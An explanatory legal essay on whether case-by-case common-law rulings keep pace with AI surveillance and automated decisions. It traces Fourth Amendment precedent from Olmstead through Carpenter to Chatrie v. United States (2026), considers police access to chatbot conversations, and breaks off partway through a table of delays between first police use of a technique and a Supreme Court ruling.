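# Can courts, ruling case by case, keep pace with AI surveillance and automated decisions?

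## How judges make rules, and what keeping pace would mean

In common law systems, judges make law by deciding individual disputes and treating earlier decisions as binding, or at least persuasive, in similar cases. This approach began in England and now operates there and in most former English colonies, including the United States, Australia, New Zealand and most of Canada. Legislatures, by contrast, make law by passing statutes, which set general rules in advance for courts to apply as cases arise.

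AI surveillance is the use of software to watch people, combine records about them and draw conclusions. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, such as a cut in a welfare payment or a match that leads to an arrest. Public bodies often adopt such systems before any legislature has written rules for them, and the disputes then go to court. American judges have the longest experience because they have spent about a century deciding how the police may use new technology. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. Whether judges can keep up with AI depends on how they make rules case by case and on what counts as keeping up.

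### From a dispute to a rule

Most lawsuits make no law at all. The parties agree on the law and disagree about who did what, and the court chooses between their accounts. A precedent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, comes from the case in which the parties dispute the law itself. The judge sets out the facts, identifies the legal question, reasons about it and answers it, and the answer settles who wins. Lawyers call that answer the holding. It binds later courts; the judge's other remarks do not. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it a merit of the common law that "it decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards", a line with which Schauer (2006) opens *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*

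A trial court hears the evidence, and the loser can appeal to a higher court. The higher court generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and rules on the law. Its ruling binds every court below it, which is how rules spread. In the American federal system, trial courts follow the court of appeals for their region, and all of them follow the Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases. Two regions can therefore have different rules on the same police technique for years. The Supreme Court also prefers lower courts to rule first. It describes itself as "a court of review, not of first view", and on that ground it left half of the dispute in *Chatrie* to the court below.

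When a court decides a case, it is often unclear how far the holding reaches. The textbook example is a 1932 British case about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the kinds of product the rule might cover: a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or anything that can injure people if someone makes it carelessly. Each description gives a rule of a different width, and judges seldom fix the wording. Police technology raises the same difficulty. A ruling on a phone company's records might be a rule about phone companies, about location, or about any revealing record a business holds.

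A court bound by a precedent must either follow it or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies another result. Suppose a court has held that anyone to whom a trustee wrongly gives trust property must return it. A later judge may let a recipient keep the property if she had already borrowed money against it. The judge must keep every condition of the old rule and add at least one more, and the winner of the old case must still win under the new, narrower rule. Even a low court can narrow a ruling of the highest court within those limits.

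Overruling is a blunter power that only some courts have. The judges declare the earlier decision wrong, and it no longer binds anyone. The Supreme Court did something close to this in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), when it abandoned an approach to informants' tips based on two of its own cases and adopted a more flexible one. An overruling normally applies to the past as well as the future, which causes problems for anyone who relied on the old rule, including the police.

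There is a respectable case that this trimming improves the law. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, modelled appeal judges who have policy preferences and can distinguish precedents with some effort. On average, in the model, the judges' biases cancel out and the law becomes more precise. But this result concerns the direction in which law evolves, not its speed, and a surveillance technique may be in use for only a few years.

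Lawyers disagree about how much judges rely on analogy when they make rules. On the traditional account, a judge sees a relevant likeness between an old case and a new one and applies the old result to the new case. Eisenberg, in *Legal Reasoning*, thinks this is largely a myth. He read all eighty-four common law cases in three randomly chosen volumes of American state reports and found three that reasoned by analogy. He thinks this is because courts have plenty of binding rules and simply apply them. That seems right for an ordinary accident, such as a roofer falling off a ladder, but less clearly right for a new sensor, for which a binding rule may not exist yet. Even then, Eisenberg expects judges to borrow or write a rule rather than rely on a loose likeness. In search law, at least, judges do rely a good deal on likeness. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that the resemblances between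 two kinds of location record "practically leap off the page".

### Two meanings of "common law"

Common law is both a body of law and a method. The body of law is the part of private law that judges made, such as contract, negligence, property and trusts. One practical reason American courts still make most of it, according to Eisenberg, is that people need many rules to plan their affairs and settle disputes, and legislatures lack the time and staff to write them.

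Judges also use this method on texts they did not write. Even in France, where the official view is that judges make no law, courts have built a vast body of decisions around five short articles on wrongs in the civil code. In the United States, the clearest example is the Constitution. Strauss (2003), in *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle*, argues that much of American constitutional law consists of precedents that evolved "in a common-law-like way", though he adds that the text still matters and settles some questions outright.

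The Fourth Amendment, the part of the Constitution that limits police searches, belongs with the method. Its rules come mostly from precedent, but a constitutional text stands behind them, and this changes what a legislature can do in reply. Legislators who dislike a judge-made rule of negligence can replace it. They can add protections to those of the Fourth Amendment, but they cannot take any away. (Some judges also use "common law" for the search rules of 1791, when the Amendment took effect. Mannheimer (2015), in *The Contingent Fourth Amendment*, finds that the Supreme Court has turned to those rules more and more, and has repeatedly found them indeterminate.)

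### The Fourth Amendment in plain words

The Amendment's fifty-four words protect people and their houses, papers and effects against "unreasonable searches and seizures", and set conditions for issuing warrants. Judges have turned this text into a sequence of questions.

Courts begin a Fourth Amendment case by asking whether the police carried out a search. If there was neither a search nor a seizure, the police need no justification under the Amendment. For a long time the courts looked for physical trespass. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967) they have mostly asked whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that society is prepared to accept as reasonable. The Supreme Court concedes that it has only "guideposts" for deciding this, not a fixed set of rules, but it insists that whether a search occurred cannot depend on what the police find.

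A search is lawful if it is reasonable. In a criminal investigation, that usually means officers must first get a warrant from a magistrate independent of the police, except in emergencies and some other situations. The magistrate can issue one only if there is probable cause. Lee (2020) complains in *Probable Cause with Teeth* that the Supreme Court has said little more about this standard than that it requires more than mere suspicion and less than the proof needed to convict. The Court has also called the standard a "fair probability" of finding evidence. The warrant must be particular, meaning it must describe what the police may search and what they may take.

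Probable cause and particularity are easy to show when the police are looking for a stolen laptop. If a witness saw the suspect carry it into his flat yesterday, the police have probable cause, and a warrant that names the flat and the laptop meets the particularity requirement. Both are much harder to show when the police want data on every phone that was near a bank, because they do not yet know whose phone they are looking for. *Chatrie* did not resolve this problem.

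A century of such rulings has produced what Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls "dozens of rules for very specific situations". Many lawyers regard these rules as an embarrassment, but Kerr views them more favorably. He argues that courts tighten the rules when technology gives the police more power and loosen them when it helps criminals, in order to restore the earlier balance.

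### From a camera to a decision

Search law focuses on the moment when the government obtains information. AI surveillance continues well past that moment and can be divided into four steps: sensing, linking records, inferring and deciding.

In an invented but ordinary case, a man in an American town receives a disability benefit. The first step is sensing. A plate reader, a camera system that logs each passing vehicle's licence plate with the time and place, records his car beside a building site at 6.40 on most weekday mornings. The second step is linking, in which software uses the vehicle register to find his name, then matches it to the list of people who draw the benefit. Up to this point, every item is true and unremarkable. The third step is inference, in which the software concludes from the pattern of times and places that he probably has a job he has not declared. Nobody has seen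 him work, and he is in fact dropping off his son. The last step is the decision, in which the benefit system suspends his payments and sends him a letter.

A clerk with a notebook could have done all of this in 1970, but hardly any office would have paid for it, and certainly not for every driver in town. Capable AI, meaning systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could run the whole chain without a clerk. Mistakes also carry through the chain. A plate misread at the roadside leads to the wrong name in the register, and then the wrong household loses its income.

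Different law applies to each step. A court might ask whether the camera's log, or the police's use of it, is a search. Linking raises the question of whether many lawful observations can add up to an unlawful one, as the mosaic theory holds. The inference may involve no new data collection, so a court may not recognise it as a search. To challenge the suspension, the man would rely mainly on his right to notice and a hearing, and on whatever the benefits statute provides.

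### What would count as keeping pace

Courts can fall behind in several ways, most of which can't be seen from the date of a judgment. Four measures distinguish them: lag, coverage, fit and effect.

Lag is the time between the first known use of a technique and a binding rule on it. Google received its first geofence warrant, an order for data on all devices near a given place at a given time, in 2016, and the Supreme Court ruled on such warrants in 2026. Police do not always announce what they use, so the true delay may be longer. Delay can also be useful. Kerr treats it as necessary for adjusting the rules successfully, and a court that rules while a technique is still changing may well have to rule again.

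Coverage concerns which practices get a rule at all. The UNC School of Government, in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant, or whether *Chatrie* affects warrants for the names of everyone who typed a certain phrase into a search engine. Coverage is hard to measure because, although rulings can be counted, there is no complete list of the practices that never reached a judge.

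A rule fits if it suits the technology now in use. In July 2025, almost a year before the judgment, Google moved its location histories onto users' devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer such warrants. A narrow reading would limit the ruling to a practice that had already ended. But the UNC School of Government observes that many other apps, including Starbucks's, still collect location data, and a broader reading would cover those too. Fit therefore depends partly on how broadly later courts read the holding, as in the ginger beer case.

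Effect means a change in anyone's conduct or in the outcome for anyone. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that "not one iota" of the majority's opinion would alter the result for Okello Chatrie, because courts still admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant. The UNC School of Government thinks he is probably right about Chatrie but still expects the decision to affect what police do next. Changes in conduct and changes in outcome need separate evidence because either can happen without the other. A defendant can lose, for example, even as police departments rewrite their forms.

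### Why police technology is the test, and where it may mislead

Fourth Amendment law offers the longest record of judges ruling on new technologies. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, an account of Kerr's recent book, traces that record from an 1886 customs case through cars, payphones and thermal imagers to smartphones. The judges gave written reasons each time, often with dissents, so a reader can compare what they expected of a technology with what happened. The Heritage Foundation calls the modern case law "extremely large" and links its size partly to the number of officers with the power to arrest, more than 750,000 state and local and some 100,000 federal.

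The record is lopsided, though, because most people who bring these disputes are criminal defendants trying to keep evidence out of their trials. *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article* (Blackman, 2011) relays Greenfield's objection that the Amendment protects everyone, though it may be enforced through people under arrest, and that the public seldom learns of the law-abiding people who suffer an intrusion. The man with the disability benefit is one of those people. He faces no charge, so he has no trial at which to challenge the evidence.

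Defendants do not raise every good argument either. Kerr argued and lost *Davis v. United States* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to exclude evidence from a search that was lawful under precedent at the time. He told an interviewer that many defence lawyers now leave novel arguments alone because even a win would not help the client. Some techniques may therefore go without a ruling for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to judge.

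The facts of a case can also distort the rule. Schauer warns that judges tend to think the dispute they must settle is more typical than it is. In location-tracking law, that dispute has twice involved a robber, while the rule covers anyone who carries a phone. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds the warning very persuasive but suspects that Schauer judges the common law too harshly overall.

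In every one of these prosecutions, the defendant's opponent is the state. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and its agents, so it gives nobody a claim against a company that builds a harmful system and sells it to private customers. Someone with that complaint has to rely on statutes or on judge-made private law, such as the negligence rule in Donoghue v Stevenson, and the century of search cases is a much weaker guide there.

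## How courts extend old search rules to new sensors

The Supreme Court seldom treats a surveillance technology as wholly new. Lawyers on each side compare it to something older, such as a sealed letter or an officer tailing a car, and the result often depends on which comparison the justices accept. Several of these comparisons worked in the original case but failed as the technology spread, so a later court had to revise them.

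### Wires and phone booths

*Olmstead v. United States* (1928) concerned federal agents who tapped the telephone lines of a Seattle bootlegging ring without entering the suspects' property. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that this was not a search, because the agents had only listened and the wires were no more part of a suspect's house than the highways they ran along. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Fourth Amendment's framers could not have foreseen wiretapping but meant to stop every unjustified intrusion on privacy, "whatever the means employed".

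Taft's comparison made the outcome depend on where the agents stood. The Court abandoned it in *Katz*, after FBI agents fixed a microphone to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded 18 minutes of a gambler's calls. The agents had not trespassed, but the Court reasoned that a man who shuts the booth door and pays for the call may assume that he is not broadcasting his words to the world. The reasonable-expectation test comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion in the case. It covers devices that touch nobody's property, but it is somewhat vague. Justice Neil Gorsuch complained in *Chatrie* that nobody knows whether judges should look for the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect.

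### Records in other people's hands

*Katz* protected a man who was trying to keep his words private, but it did not settle what happens when someone gives the information to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court likened him to a person who tells someone about his affairs and takes the risk that the listener will pass the information on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police had a phone company record the numbers a man dialled at home. The Court compared the company's switching equipment to the operator who used to connect calls by hand and had to hear the number to do so.

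These two cases produced the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In the 1970s the doctrine covered a few kinds of business record. But its reasoning put no limit on how much information it could cover, so it applied equally to a company that stores its customers' letters, photographs and location records.

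### From a beeper to a phone

The Court was similarly permissive about tracking on public roads in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers followed a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a beeper, a small radio transmitter, hidden in a drum of chloroform. Anyone on the road could have watched the car go by, so the Court regarded the beeper as an aid to ordinary visual surveillance. The defendant warned that this reasoning would let officials track any citizen at any time. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the technology allowed that. A year later, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private house was a search.

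The Supreme Court also relied on the protection of the home in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The government argued that the device only measured heat on the outside wall and revealed nothing intimate. Justice Antonin Scalia instead compared its use to entering the house, where an officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. His rule applied when police used a device that the general public did not use to learn about the inside of a home, so it offered little help to someone tracked on the road by a cheap device.

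In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Under *Knotts* this looked lawful, since the car was on public roads. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, found a search because the officers had physically trespassed on the car. He compared the tracker to a constable hiding in a coach in 1791. Justice Alito replied that this would have taken a gigantic coach or a very tiny constable. He and three others, joined on this point by Justice Sotomayor, thought the long monitoring itself invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. The trespass theory could not have lasted long on its own, because most people already carried phones that police could track without touching them.

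In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court considered whether officers who arrest someone may look through his phone without a warrant, as they may look through his pockets. The government compared the phone to other things people carry, but the Court rejected the comparison because a phone holds "vast quantities of personal information." Everyone agreed that looking through the phone was a search, so the ruling did not address the third-party doctrine. It established that the amount of data could defeat an otherwise sound analogy.

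The two lines of precedent conflicted in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies obtained a suspect's cell-site records, a log of the cell towers his phone had connected to, from his wireless carriers. The records could be treated as information he had given to the carriers, as in *Miller*, or as police tracking of his movements, as in *Jones*. Chief Justice John Roberts found the tracking comparison closer and gave two reasons for not applying *Miller* and *Smith*. Location records are far more revealing than dialled numbers or bank slips, and people don't really "share" them, since a phone generates them simply by being on and people can hardly live without one. He called the ruling narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in force and did not decide whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would count as a search.

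### Two accounts of what the judges are doing

Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment theory explains much of this history. The thermal imager let officers learn from the street what they once had to enter a house to see, so the Court treated its use like an entry. Cars made policing harder because a smuggler could drive away while an officer fetched a warrant, so since 1925 the Court has let officers search cars without one if they have probable cause. Kerr can even fit *Smith* into the pattern. The telephone let plotters talk without leaving home to meet where people could see them, and the third-party doctrine gave the police back roughly what they had lost. The justices sometimes describe their work similarly. In *Kyllo* they aimed to preserve the "degree of privacy against government" that people had when the Amendment took effect, and Justice Kagan repeated the line in *Chatrie*.

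The theory explains the direction of a change better than where it should stop, because lawyers can start from different but fair descriptions of the past and reach opposite results. In *Chatrie*, Alito imagined that the defendant had hired a travel agency, which recorded his road trips and used the records to develop and advertise its business. A nineteenth-century grand jury could have demanded those records without conducting a search, so on his account the police had gained no power that needed correcting. Kagan started instead with the officers of an earlier age, who could not have followed everyone everywhere.

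The mosaic theory, a narrower account, grew out of the *Jones* litigation. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a month of tracking was a search, even though each trip was visible to the public, because the pattern of trips revealed things that no single trip did. The five justices who relied on privacy in *Jones* reasoned in much the same way, and in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court read their opinions as recognising an expectation of privacy in "the whole of" a person's physical movements.

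Kerr, writing soon after *Jones*, urged courts to reject the mosaic theory. Judges had always assessed an investigation one step at a time, deciding whether each act was a search when the officer did it. Under the mosaic theory, a lawful act can become part of a search because of what other officers did last week. Courts must then decide how long is too long, whether to count camera footage and phone records together, and whether a gap in the monitoring restarts the count. A court that finds a search under the theory must also decide whether to exclude all the evidence or only what the police gathered after their monitoring became a search. Any answer would depend on the capabilities of a particular device, which would soon change.

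These objections are serious for an officer who has to decide whether to get a warrant. They are weaker against the underlying insight, since a year of someone's movements plainly reveals more than a single trip to the shops does. *Chatrie* kept that insight for phone location but avoided most of the counting.

### Two hours around a credit union

At about 4.50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. The police learned from witnesses and camera footage only that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone. In June they asked a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant addressed to Google. More than 500 million people had switched on a Google service called Location History, which logged the position of their phones about every two minutes, even when the phones were not in use.

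The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and followed a three-step procedure that Google had developed with law enforcement. Google first gave officers location data, without names, for all 19 users whose phones it had placed inside the circle between 4.20 and 5.20. The officers narrowed these to nine, and Google supplied data on each of them from 3.50 to 5.50, including their movements outside the circle. The officers then chose three users, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it.

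The magistrate did not help choose the nine or the three. The warrant said only that the officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew of the crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers first wanted the extra data on all 19 and relented because Google insisted. Three of the nine trails led to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

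The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that acquiring Google's Location History data was a search. Kagan's opinion, for five of the six, relied mainly on *Carpenter*. The cell-site records in *Carpenter* placed a phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, while Location History could place it within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. Carpenter's carrier logged his location 101 times a day on average, while Google logged a typical Location History user's about 720 times. Police could trace past movements equally easily with either kind of record. Google's users, unlike a carrier's customers, also consulted and edited the records themselves, as "a personal journal". Kagan put the records in the same class as emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

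She thought the resemblance was obvious, but not all of the lower-court judges had seen it. The federal appeals court that covers Virginia had split seven to seven on whether there was a search.

### Why two hours was enough

The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much about anyone's life. *Carpenter* had involved seven days and had not decided the question for shorter periods, and *Knotts* had allowed police to follow a suspect for several hours.

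Kagan answered that location records from even a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer. A geofence makes this easier because officers can choose the place, and they could draw one around a gun show or a political rally as easily as around a bank. She also denied that Fourth Amendment protection begins only after the police have learned a certain amount. The rug in *Kyllo* was enough, and so were the 18 minutes of recordings in *Katz*. She added that a two-hour limit on searching a database that holds everything is more a convenience to officers than a restraint, because they already know which two hours they want.

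Kagan replied that *Knotts* concerned a crude device on public roads, while a phone goes indoors with its owner. The government conceded at oral argument that following someone into a private residence for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's argument, since officers cannot know whether he went home until they look.

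A footnote raises practical problems much like those in Kerr's list of objections to the mosaic theory. If six hours were the limit, could an officer request one six-hour block, skip half an hour and then request another? Would separate state and federal investigations get six hours each? Courts do not have to answer these questions under the majority's rule, because any request to a company for a phone's location history is a search. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, nonetheless finds three separate grounds for protection in the opinion: the kind of data, the method of surveillance and the amount collected. If that reading is right, the amount collected still matters for technologies that do not qualify on the other two grounds.

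### Why giving the data to Google did not matter

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that although carrying a phone may be unavoidable, Location History was optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on. In its view, Chatrie had chosen to share his movements and had to accept the consequences.

The majority answered partly by pointing to Google's conduct. Google prompted people to turn the service on when they opened an account and again when they set up its apps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and it did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location or that the police might obtain the data. The one-third figure was also doubtful, because it seemed to include account holders in countries where the service was illegal.

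Kagan's broader answer was that a feature's popularity is a poor test. The government's lawyer had said that the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of active users had opted in. Kagan asked what would happen if a popular feature fell out of fashion, or if nearly everyone in one age group used it and hardly anyone else did. Almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, requires some kind of opt-in, so she concluded that they do not give up protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

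This is a large step from *Carpenter*, where Roberts stressed that a phone creates cell-site records without its owner doing anything beyond switching it on. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but dissented because she thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements, so the precedent did not cover his case.

### Property, and the trouble with bank records

Gorsuch agreed that there was a search but would drop the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment protects "effects", which in 1791 meant personal property of almost any kind, so he asked whether the location data belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms called it "your" information. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it against unauthorised access. Virginia's computer crime statute also classes computer data as property. Gorsuch reasoned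 that Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet. In his view, the government searched Chatrie's property when it made Google go through the data, and again when officers examined the results.

Alito replied that nobody owns facts. The police never received the Location History files, only a spreadsheet that Google had compiled from them. If Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, he could not have objected to the police asking his proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union. This argument seems good for the spreadsheet, but it would not justify taking the memoir itself.

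Alito's strongest argument against the majority was about where its rule stops. *Miller* is still good law, so the police need no warrant under the Fourth Amendment for bank records. Yet card payments can show which church someone gives money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, and cards are nearly as necessary to modern life as phones. Alito asked whether the rule would cover Amazon purchases, Google searches, Venmo payments and location data from Apple Pay. He accepted that limits based on duration also raise awkward questions, but blamed *Carpenter* for creating them.

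Kagan did not address purchases or search history. She answered with *Carpenter*'s two reasons, that phone location is uniquely revealing and that people do not share it in any normal sense. Both are less convincing as grounds for treating location differently from a modern bank account than they were for a box of cheques in 1976. Ownership cannot be what separates the protected records from the rest, because *Carpenter* protected cell-site records that most customers have never heard of. This undercuts another argument she might have made, that a location journal belongs to the user while a bank's ledger belongs to the bank.

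In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court recognised a privacy interest in Google search history, but under the state's constitution. At the federal level, according to the UNC School of Government, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. Solove expects the Supreme Court to limit many earlier cases, or parts of them, to their own facts because it is reluctant to overrule them. Under that approach, which is typical of common law, *Miller* would still be binding on bank slips but on little else.

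### A test case: conversations with a chatbot

Suppose a restaurant burns down and the police suspect its owner. For months she has been typing to an AI chatbot about her debts, her marriage and, more recently, her fire insurance. The police ask the chatbot's operator for two days of these conversations without a warrant.

Under the majority's reasoning, this is probably a search. The conversations resemble a journal at least as much as a list of map coordinates does, and they are similar to the emails and documents that Kagan named. Covering only two days does not prevent it from being a search. Before *Chatrie*, lawyers seeking protection had to argue that chatbots are as essential to modern life as phones. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel that was already making this argument. Lawyers need it less now that the Court has declined to judge each app by how indispensable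 it is.

The holding in *Chatrie* covers only location, though. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, warn lawyers not to rely on it alone and point to *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. A prompt, like an email, is something the user wrote and entrusted to a company. The government could answer that the woman was writing to the company's own software and wanted it to read her words, whereas someone sending an email uses the provider to reach another person. That argument has some force, but Google's customers also wanted its software to use their location, for traffic reports and recommendations, and this did not count against them.

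Gorsuch would begin with the terms of service and the property law of her state. She has a strong claim if, under the terms, she owns the conversations and can export and delete them. Her claim is weaker if the company reserves broad rights, so two people with identical conversations on different services might get different protection. Deleting a conversation may also not erase it. Suarez and Mieczkowski note that, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a federal court ordered OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to preserve chats that users had deleted. Labels that the company attached to her account, such as a note that she might be dangerous, would be even harder to claim as her property.

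Alito would most likely find no search. She chose to use the service, and she gave the information to a business that may use it for its own purposes, just as the depositor did in *Miller*. He stressed that Google was "no neutral custodian", so he might hesitate more over a paid service that promised never to use the conversations. His argument about the spreadsheet would not apply, because here the police would be taking her words themselves. But he also argued that an order to produce a company's documents was not traditionally a search, and that argument would still apply.

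The three approaches differ most if she pasted her bank statement into the chat. *Miller* would let the police get the statement from the bank without a warrant, but under the majority's reasoning they would probably need one to get the same figures from the chatbot company. Gorsuch might protect both copies, depending on who owns them, and Alito would probably protect neither. The majority's odd-looking result follows from extending *Carpenter* without overruling *Miller*.

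### What courts have said about chat records so far

In May 2026, just before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Reported rulings from 2026 mostly concern other questions.

The best known is *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy. As Jones Day (2026) recounts, a federal judge in New York held in February that the documents were not privileged, partly because users have no "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly available AI platform. That line should not carry much weight in search cases, though prosecutors will want to quote it. Privilege can keep a document from the government altogether, while the Fourth Amendment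 usually just requires a warrant. A diary, for example, is not privileged, but the police still need a warrant to take it from a desk. The judge also ruled four months before *Chatrie*. Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) adds that his reliance on the platform's privacy policy would apply equally to Gmail and Outlook, whose policies are much the same.

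Judges disagree about privilege. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York state judge who refused to let a party in a civil suit obtain an opponent's ChatGPT records, reasoning that the records were preparation for litigation.

In *United States v. Kim*, the government had a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records. The judge first told OpenAI not to respond while she considered the defendant's objections, according to Inner City Press (2026). Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she then refused to quash the warrant but allowed him to claim privilege over particular items later. She did not decide whether the government needed a warrant.

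Investigators have also used conversations with chatbots to try to identify unknown suspects. The Congressional Research Service describes a child exploitation case from September 2025 in which a suspect told an undercover agent about some of his exchanges with ChatGPT, including one where he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Federal prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt. A request this specific may pick out one person, but a request for everyone who asked how to start a fire would raise the question *Chatrie* left open, which is whether a warrant can authorise a search through the records of people whom nobody suspects.

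The police may currently be getting warrants for chats because of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what communications providers may disclose. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre at Stanford Law School, argues that the Act requires a warrant for both users' prompts and the model's responses. That reading is now in some doubt. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to unseal the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in lawsuits by victims, their families and the provincial government. According to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026), the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The dispute was about sealing court records, and she did not rule that the Act doesn't apply. If other judges do, the police could try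 to get chats with a subpoena, and a court would then have to decide whether that is a search.

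## From first police use to a binding rule

The Supreme Court can rule on a police technique only when a dispute about it reaches the Court. Someone must find out that the police used the technique and must have standing, meaning a personal injury that a court will recognise. That person also needs a reason to challenge the technique, must not give up the argument by pleading guilty, and must raise it early and clearly enough for an appeal court to consider it. Disputes end at each of these points, often for reasons unrelated to how intrusive the technique is.

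### Cases that never arrive

A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one model, imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and position. For years, police departments that wanted one had to sign a secrecy agreement with the FBI. Baltimore's agreement required prosecutors to drop a case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal the device. In 2015, a Baltimore detective testified that his department had used the device about 4,300 times since 2007. In 2016, a Maryland appeal court held in *State v. Andrews* that police need a warrant to use one. The officers in that case had obtained a court order, but their application described an older, less intrusive technique that records dialled numbers, so the judge who signed the order did not know he was approving a cell-site simulator. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the device.

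Knowing that a programme exists isn't enough to challenge it in court either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 statute that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They dealt with the kind of people the government was likely to target, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their own messages or was certain to intercept them. The government kept its list of targets secret, so hardly anyone could have shown this.

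The Court reasoned in part that criminal defendants could bring the challenge instead, because the government had to tell them when it used such evidence. It emerged later in 2013 that the Justice Department had not been telling them. The American Civil Liberties Union gained standing through a leak rather than government notice. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed a secret order for the phone records of Verizon's customers, and the group could show that it was one of them. A federal appeals court accepted that it had standing and ruled in 2015 that the phone records programme was unlawful.

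Guilty pleas remove far more cases. The Supreme Court noted in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) that pleas produce 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state ones. A federal defendant who pleads guilty normally loses the right to contest a search on appeal, unless the judge and the prosecutor both consent to a conditional plea that preserves it. Danny Kyllo and Okello Chatrie both entered conditional pleas, so two of the leading rulings on police technology exist partly because prosecutors agreed to let the defendants appeal.

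Prosecutors can also avoid a ruling by offering a lenient deal. In a Florida robbery case, a judge ordered the police to show the defence their cell-site simulator. The defendant, Tadrae McKenzie, faced at least four years in prison but accepted the prosecutors' offer of six months' probation. The deal left the public without a ruling, though no sensible lawyer would have advised him to refuse it for the sake of a precedent.

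A defendant who does appeal can still bring the wrong argument. Justice Gorsuch thought Timothy Carpenter might have had a good claim based on property law, but Carpenter had not properly made it, and Gorsuch dissented. Chatrie opened his brief with the property claim and got Gorsuch's vote. Defendants can also assert only their own rights. The geofence in *Chatrie* covered a church, but Justice Alito observed that Chatrie claimed no privacy there and could not assert anyone else's. Sixteen of the 19 people whose data Google first handed over were never identified to the police. They faced no prosecution in which they could object, and most of them probably don't know that Google shared their data.

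### How long the delays were

The table gives the delay for five techniques that did reach the Supreme Court. Wiretaps have two rows because the Court changed its mind.

| Technique | First known police use | Facts of the case | Ruling | Years from first use | Years from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps (*Olmstead*) | About 1895 | 1924 | June 1928 | About 33 | About 4 |
| Wiretaps (*Katz*) | About 1895 | February 1965 | December 1967 | About 72 | Under 3 |
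| Thermal imagers (*Kyllo*) | By 1991 | January 1992 | June 2001 | At least 10 | 9 |
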